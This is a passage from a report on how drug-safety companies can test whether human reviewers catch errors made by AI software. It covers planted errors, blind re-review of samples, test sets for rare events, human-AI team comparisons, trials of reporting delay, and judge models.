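The argument does count against crediting reviewers with a catch rate that nobody has measured. The company could first rate the risk of its software as if no one reviewed the output, and choose its tests by that rating. It could then credit the reviewers only with the share of errors they have been shown to catch. If the software gets 5 per cent of labels wrong and reviewers catch 40 per cent of those errors, the company should expect 3 per cent of labels to go out wrong. If it had assumed that reviewers catch 90 per cent, it would have expected only 0.5 per cent. If it later cuts the review to a tenth of the labels, the expected figure rises to 4.8 per cent, and the company should raise the risk rating accordingly.

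## Testing whether review works

The override rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers change, does not by itself show whether reviewers catch the software's errors. Suppose reviewers change 2 per cent of the labels that a company's software proposes. The software may have got 2 per cent of labels wrong, with reviewers catching every error, or 10 per cent wrong, with reviewers catching only a fifth of the errors. It may also have made no errors, in which case the reviewers replaced correct labels with wrong ones.

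A sign-off rate of 100 per cent shows only that somebody clicked on every report. Review times are a little more useful because they can reveal that no real review took place, though a long time doesn't prove that a review was careful. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word email takes about a minute and a half to read, so a reviewer who regularly confirms such emails within ten seconds cannot be reading them properly.

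All these figures come from the review itself. To estimate the detection rate in the formula for errors removed, a company needs the correct answers for at least some reports from another source.

### Testing people and software together

CIOMS says in section 5.4 of its report that when software is meant to support people's decisions, the evaluation should cover the "human-AI team". It acknowledges that drug safety has little experience of such studies. At a minimum, they would have to allow for differences in skill and preferences between reviewers. For example, a company that tests only its two most experienced reviewers will learn little about how well a contractor's newest recruit would work with the software.

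The right answers can also be hard to obtain. In signal detection, researchers can't hide past discoveries from the experts they test, so an assessor may remember that a drug turned out to damage the liver. And if the team is supposed to do better than unaided experts, those experts' judgement is a poor standard for marking it. Seriousness labels are easier to test because researchers can check whether the email mentions a hospital stay.

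For software that extracts adverse events, CIOMS suggests asking whether people can readily spot its errors and whether the whole process works better than a fully manual one. It cites *Validation of a Natural Language Machine Learning Model for Safety Literature Surveillance* (Park, Djelassi and colleagues, 2024), a study at AstraZeneca, where safety teams sort through thousands of scientific articles to decide which ones need review. The researchers ran a model on this task under real working conditions while the teams did the same work in parallel. They mainly measured recall, because an article the model wrongly rejects could contain a safety signal.

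The model's recall was comparable to the teams'. AstraZeneca accepted it only for products where the study had rigorously shown non-inferiority, meaning that the model was not worse than the manual process by more than a margin fixed in advance. This restriction is sensible, but it may exclude drugs that few people write about. Suppose the model and a team each find 90 per cent of the relevant articles, they miss articles independently of each other, and the company would accept recall up to 10 percentage points lower from the model. A test at the usual 5 per cent level would need about 110 relevant articles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing non-inferiority. Collecting that many would take eleven years for a drug with ten relevant articles a year.

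Park and colleagues all worked for AstraZeneca, which funded the study, but its prospective design is a strength. The study compares software with people, though, and doesn't measure how well people catch the software's errors when they work with it. CIOMS's second question therefore remains largely unanswered.

Newer work on literature screening has similar limits. DIA Global Forum's *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* describes a test of whether a commercial language model could answer three screening questions and summarise articles for later human review. Testing that review would also require counting the faulty summaries that reviewers accept. *Post-market surveillance for literature on QuantiFERON TB Gold Plus* compares a software-assisted search for articles about a tuberculosis test with a manual search. QIAGEN, which makes the test,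 helped develop the software. Even an impartial comparison of two searches can't show how many articles both missed.

A company that wants to know whether its own review works has four main options.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors in the reviewers' work | What share of those errors reviewers notice | How many errors the software really makes |
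| Have a second person blindly review a random sample, including cases the software passed over | Roughly how many errors remain after the whole process | Errors that both people overlook |
| Compare the person alone, the software alone and both together | Whether the combination improves on either | Whether the result lasts after months of routine work |
| Run a randomised trial that measures delay or harm | Whether review changes what happens to reports or patients | Which part of the review made the difference, unless the trial varies it |

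### Planting known errors

Airports have long used planted errors in a method called threat image projection. The system occasionally inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the system displays a message saying the weapon was not real and records whether she found it. The method measures her performance during ordinary work and also gives her practice.

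To test a reviewer, a drug company could take an old report in which the software correctly found a hospital stay, delete the stay from the extract, change the label to non-serious, and put the report in the reviewer's queue with the original email attached. It would have to block the altered report from leaving the company. It should also plant some unaltered reports whose correct labels it knows, because otherwise a reviewer who marks every report serious would get a perfect score.

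If reviewers miss a share *m* of such errors, and each error is an independent test, the chance that they catch all *n* of them is:

chance of a perfect score = (1 − m)ⁿ

Reviewers who miss 5 per cent of errors have a 0.048 chance of catching all 59 planted errors. So if reviewers catch all 59, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that their miss rate for such errors is below 5 per cent. With 58 planted errors, the chance would be slightly above 0.05, which is just too high for 95 per cent confidence. If reviewers miss one, the company needs 93 planted errors to support the same claim, and if they miss two, it needs 124. To support a miss rate below 1 per cent, reviewers would have to catch 299 out of 299.

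A rough estimate is usually enough for a company to discover a serious problem. If its reviewers catch 24 of 59 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 29 to 53 per cent. That is wide, but it rules out the 90 per cent that an optimistic risk assessment might have assumed.

A team's result may hide differences between its members. If five reviewers share the 59 errors, each gets about 12. A reviewer who misses one error in ten still has a 28 per cent chance of catching all 12, so a perfect score would be only weak evidence of her own reliability.

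Planting errors can also change the detection rate it is meant to measure. With the better software in the earlier example, a reviewer who checks 200 cases a day encounters one real error a week. Planting one error a day makes errors about six times as common. Given the low-prevalence effect, she may then notice more of the real errors too, which is a good reason to keep planting them. But if the company stops, it shouldn't expect her detection rate to stay the same.

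Reviewers may recognise the planted reports, which is a harder problem. An airport screener who has seen the same stored image of a gun several times may remember it. In drug safety, an old date, an invented-sounding name or a product that the company no longer sells could reveal that a report is a test. Suppose reviewers recognise half of the planted reports and always correct them, but notice only 40 per cent of the errors in the rest. Their measured detection rate would be 70 per cent, although their rate for real errors would be closer to 40 per cent.

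The company can check for this after the test by showing reviewers a mix of planted and ordinary reports and asking which are planted. If they do no better than chance, recognition probably isn't a large problem. To keep reviewers from feeling tricked, the company can tell them in advance that it plants errors, without saying when. It can also use the early results to improve the screen or adjust the time allowed for review before it uses results to judge anyone.

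Reinserting mistakes the software made produces more realistic tests than inventing new ones. But the company knows only about mistakes that somebody found, and these tend not to include the ones that are hardest to find. It should therefore add other kinds of errors, such as an overlooked hospital stay that was mentioned only in an attachment.

If the company plants the error directly in a reviewer's queue, it can't tell whether such a report would normally reach her. To test coverage as well, it could email the general inbox about a fictional patient with yellow eyes and see whether anyone opens the email as a possible case report. If the intake filter puts the email under refunds, the reviewers will never see it, so training them would not help.

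### Reading a random sample again

Planted errors show how reviewers respond to known faults, but a company also needs to find the faults it doesn't know about. To find them, a second reviewer can read and label a random sample of the original messages without seeing the software's answers or the first reviewer's. A third person then settles any disagreements.

FDA safety reviewers prepared one set of duplicate reports in roughly this way. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025) describes how at least two reviewers annotated 12 case series and another resolved any disagreements. For a second, larger set, the FDA's own software proposed the duplicates and one reviewer confirmed them. This takes less work per report, but the resulting set can't include duplicates that the software failed to propose.

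The overlap between two reviewers' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose that, in a large sample, the ordinary reviewer found 40 errors and the blind reviewer found 50, and that 30 errors were on both lists. The ordinary reviewer found 30 of the 50 errors the blind reviewer found, which suggests a detection rate of 60 per cent. If the 40 errors she found were 60 per cent of the total, the sample contained about 67. Together the reviewers found 60, so both missed about seven. This assumes that the blind reviewer was no more likely to find errors the ordinary reviewer had found than errors she had missed. In practice, some errors are harder for everyone to find, so the true detection rate is probably lower than 60 per cent and the number of remaining errors higher than seven.

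The sample must include cases that the software passed over, and this can require a lot of reading. *Validation and Transparency in AI systems for pharmacovigilance* (Ohana, 2021) reports a literature-screening system that removed 55 per cent of irrelevant articles on average when set to keep 99 per cent of the suspected adverse-event articles. If such a system screened 10,000 articles, 500 of them relevant, it would discard 5,230, including five relevant ones. A reviewer who read a random 500 of the discarded articles would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding none of those five. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to read nearly 2,400.

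The sample is still worth taking, because it would quickly reveal a filter that had started to discard 10 per cent of the relevant articles. Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines regulator, describes a planned system that will rank hospital documents by how likely they are to mention an adverse drug reaction and show experts the highest-ranked summaries each day. The experts' feedback can then recalibrate the model. If they give feedback only on those summaries, they won't know which reactions the model ranked too low. Mixing in a few low-ranked documents at random each day would start to reveal them.

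Rare errors also make the result imprecise for cases that people did review. In the earlier example, a full review left 222 serious reports in a pile of about 70,000 labelled non-serious. A blind reader who checked 1,000 reports from that pile would find about three serious ones. The company could then conclude only that the pile probably contains between 40 and 620 serious reports.

### Why rare events make test sets misleading

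Testers can avoid reading thousands of correct cases by building a test set with many errors in it. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, warn that this can make a system look better than it is, because the balance between positive and negative cases is unrealistic or because the set has too few difficult positive cases. Duplicate detection is one of their three examples from drug safety.

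Duplicates are extraordinarily rare if one counts pairs of reports. CIOMS calculates that in a database of one million reports where 10 per cent have a single duplicate, only one random pair in ten million is a duplicate. Precision, the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates, depends on this prevalence *p* as well as on the system's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = r × p / [r × p + f × (1 − p)]

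Suppose a program finds 80 per cent of duplicates and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other pairs. On a test set with 500 duplicates and 500 other pairs, it would flag about 400 duplicates and perhaps one other pair, for a precision above 99 per cent. Among ten million random pairs containing one duplicate, the same program would probably find the duplicate but would also flag about 10,000 wrong pairs, so it would be useless without another filter.

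To measure precision realistically, Barrett and colleagues at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre ran their new duplicate detector on random pairs of drug reports from VigiBase until it had flagged 100, which took 20.5 billion pairs. A doctor examined the 100 and judged 54 to be duplicates. The older method took 22.2 billion pairs to flag 100, and 41 of those were duplicates. For vaccine reports, 92 of the 100 pairs flagged by the new method were duplicates. A second person also labelled all the pairs, and the two had moderate to substantial agreement, with a kappa of 0.67 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance), so the reference answers were themselves partly a matter of judgement.

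The team estimated recall using duplicates supplied by national regulators and other organisations. Random pairs couldn't provide a good estimate, because nobody could read billions of unflagged pairs to find the missed duplicates. Recall for medicines depended heavily on the test set, ranging from 40 to 86 per cent. Many of the supplied pairs had an identifier linking one report to the other, which made them easier to detect than usual, so the team also measured recall without using that link. But some pairs had lost so much detail before reaching VigiBase that no person could have recognised them as duplicates there either.

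An overall figure can also hide a severe failure in one country. In an African country with 19,042 reports, the older method flagged 42,933 pairs as duplicates. Removing the suspected duplicates would have cut the total by 30 per cent, to 13,363 reports. The doctor examined 15 of the flagged pairs and found no true duplicates. This small sample is compatible with up to about 18 per cent of the flagged pairs being real duplicates, but it is enough to show that nobody should delete those reports automatically. The new method flagged 409 pairs, and six of the 15 that the doctor checked were duplicates.

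Tests of reviewers have the same two problems, and the balance of cases may distort them even more. A person may become less attentive after 500 correct cases in a row, while software that classifies each case separately is unaffected by earlier ones. If half the reports in a reviewer's test contain errors, she has good reason to search carefully. The experiments on prescribing and mammography also included far more errors than most reviewers would see in practice, so they are better evidence that wrong advice influences people than of the exact rate at which people miss rare errors.

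A more realistic test contains fewer errors, so it measures reviewers' detection rate less precisely. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) notes that some rare findings had only 3 to 21 positive examples, so chance dominated the estimates. If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 errors, the measured detection rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 49 to 94 per cent. The company can use a test set with many errors to learn which ones reviewers find difficult, and plant errors at a low rate in their normal work to learn how often reviewers miss errors there.

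Noren and colleagues also propose examining individual cases in a structured way alongside the statistics. CIOMS gives an example from software that removes people's names from reports. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (Meldau, Bista and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained for this task on reports to the UK's Yellow Card scheme. If such a model leaves in a full name after "Mr", the mistake looks trivial and could undermine trust in the model. If it leaves in "AF", even an expert may not know whether the letters are a patient's initials or stand for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. Each error counts as one missed name in the statistics, even though the two are so different. Similarly, a reviewer who overlooks "I spent three nights in hospital" needs a different remedy from one who is unsure whether an afternoon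 in an emergency department counts as an admission.

### The person, the software and both

To learn whether a reviewer adds anything, the company has to compare how well the software does with and without her. Comparing reviewers who use the software with reviewers working alone shows instead whether the software helps them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes both comparisons in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the combination.

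The combinations did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an average of 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Using standard deviations lets researchers combine experiments with different scoring systems.

Which partner was stronger made a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 below the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, which used AI with an accuracy of 73 per cent in both:

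| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This seems plausible, but the experiments did not directly test it. The results also varied greatly for other reasons, and most of that variation remains unexplained.

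For drug safety, the meta-analysis is a reason not to assume that a person plus software must be better than software alone. Choosing a seriousness label is a decision task, and combinations showed a performance loss on decision tasks (−0.27) and a possible gain on content-creation tasks (0.19, though this could be due to chance). People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, much as a reviewer does. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, so adding either to the review screen is unlikely to be a reliable fix.

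But overall accuracy does not measure risk. As the earlier example of needless upgrades showed, reviewers can increase the total number of wrong labels and still reduce harm by catching missed serious reports. Noren and colleagues similarly recommend setting targets that reflect how serious each kind of error is. A company should decide on those weightings before it sees the results, or it could choose ones that favour its existing arrangement.

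The experiments also ended before most current language models existed. The later studies of Spanish family doctors and British breast-screening readers gave mixed results, and neither shows on its own whether the person improved on the software across all cases. As models get better, people may make the result worse in more tasks, as they did with the hotel reviews, but that depends on whether reviewers still have information that the software lacks.

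The company also needs to keep measuring how well people perform without the software, which gets harder once everyone uses it. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring health professionals to practise important tasks regularly without AI so that they stay proficient. If a drug-safety department recorded the results, it would also have an up-to-date measure of its staff's unaided performance.

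### Measuring delay and harm

A reviewer who catches many errors in a test could still make little difference if corrections arrive too late. To measure that difference directly, the company could run a trial that randomly assigns incoming reports to the usual review or to a different one, such as one where the reviewer reads the email before seeing the software's label. It would then compare how many serious reports in each group would have missed the 15-day deadline.

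A large company could feasibly run such a trial. In the earlier example, 2 per cent of serious reports have the wrong label without review, and about 0.74 per cent do after a good full review. A trial would need about 1,300 serious reports in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, or about 8,900 reports in total if 30 per cent are serious. Independent readers would have to check all of them without knowing which group each belonged to, which would take about 890 hours at six minutes per report. Comparing two kinds of review would take more reports, because the difference between them would probably be smaller.

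The readers should finish within a few days of each report's arrival. If the review had missed a serious report, the company could then correct it before the deadline and count it as one that would have been late. This makes it easier to justify even a comparison in which some reports get no ordinary review, because no patient loses the protection of a timely report.

Harm to patients is much harder to measure. Suppose one in every 200 late reports would have led to an earlier warning about a drug if it had arrived on time. The 378 corrections in the full-review example would then bring forward about two warnings a year, which is too few for a useful comparison. The patients who benefited might also never have heard of the company's review. Delay is therefore the more practical outcome to measure, though it matters only because some delays eventually hurt someone. Hospitals can measure harm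 from reviewed alarms more easily, because deaths within 30 days of an alert are common enough to count.

### Testing the alternatives

If tests show that reviewers catch 40 per cent of errors, the company might ask whether something else would catch more, such as a second language model that compares each summary with the original email. CIOMS says that such judge models can handle large volumes, but that they must be strong, should ideally differ from the model they check, and typically need calibration against human judgements. Kellogg and colleagues likewise say that judge models need validation and oversight of their own.

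A company can test a judge with the same planted errors it uses for people. Thousands of them would cost little, and their frequency would not affect the judge's performance if it examined each report separately. Suppose a reviewer misses 60 of 100 planted omissions and the judge misses 30, including 25 that the reviewer also missed. Adding the judge reduces the missed omissions from 60 to 25, if somebody acts on its warnings. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed only 18. The company should repeat the test after every update to either model. CIOMS suggests checking known pairs of inputs and outputs whenever a system changes, and that would work well here.

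False alarms also matter. If 1 in 1,000 summaries has an error, a judge that finds 90 per cent of the errors but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good summaries would flag about 209 of every 10,000, nine of them correctly. A reviewer could spend much more time on each of those 209 than she could if she had to read all 10,000, but she would find nothing wrong in about 96 per cent of them and might start to dismiss the warnings.

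Fixed rules, such as the one for grave reactions that Ball and Dal Pan proposed, are simpler. A program could search each original message for words such as "hospital", "intensive care" and "died", in every language the company receives, and send any match labelled non-serious to a reviewer. It would miss "they kept me in for three nights", and it would flag a message from someone who merely mentions working in a hospital. But anyone can see why it flagged a report, and the same message always gets the same result.

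Rules can also overwhelm the people who check their results. Barrett and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the older statistical method found duplicates that regulators' rule-based systems had missed. The rules had flagged some other duplicates, but human assessors, overwhelmed by false alarms, had wrongly dismissed them. The new detector still uses some simple rules. For example, it compares two reports only if they share at least one drug and their reactions affect at least one common organ system or similar category. A company can use both rules and a model, and it can plant errors to test whether an added rule finds any that the model misses.

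Kellogg and colleagues propose another check, capability-based monitoring, for hospitals that use one language model for several tasks. Hospitals would combine the errors from all tasks that depend on the same ability, such as summarising, instead of monitoring each task separately. In a hypothetical example, a model occasionally leaves information out of hospital summaries, consultation notes and discharge instructions. Each task has too few omissions to raise concern, but by looking at them together, staff discover that the model fails when the input is too long. They can then shorten the input for all three tasks.

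Combining error counts from tasks that use the same model can give stronger evidence of a fault than the count from any one task. Suppose a drug company uses one model to summarise emails, scientific articles and follow-up letters, and normally expects one serious omission a month in each. By chance, a given task would have three or more omissions in about 8 per cent of months, while the three tasks together would have nine or more in only about 0.4 per cent. But combining counts can also make a fault that affects only one task harder to detect. If there are five omissions in the emails and one in each of the other tasks, the email count is stronger evidence of a problem than the total.

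Kellogg and colleagues propose this but do not measure whether it reduces errors. It also relies on a person or a tool to notice the omissions. They suggest frequent automated screening, with people reviewing the flagged cases, and expect that very high-risk uses will still need human oversight and monitoring of the specific task. A drug company that tried this would also need people to compare some unflagged summaries with the original emails, or it would count only the omissions its automated checker could recognise.
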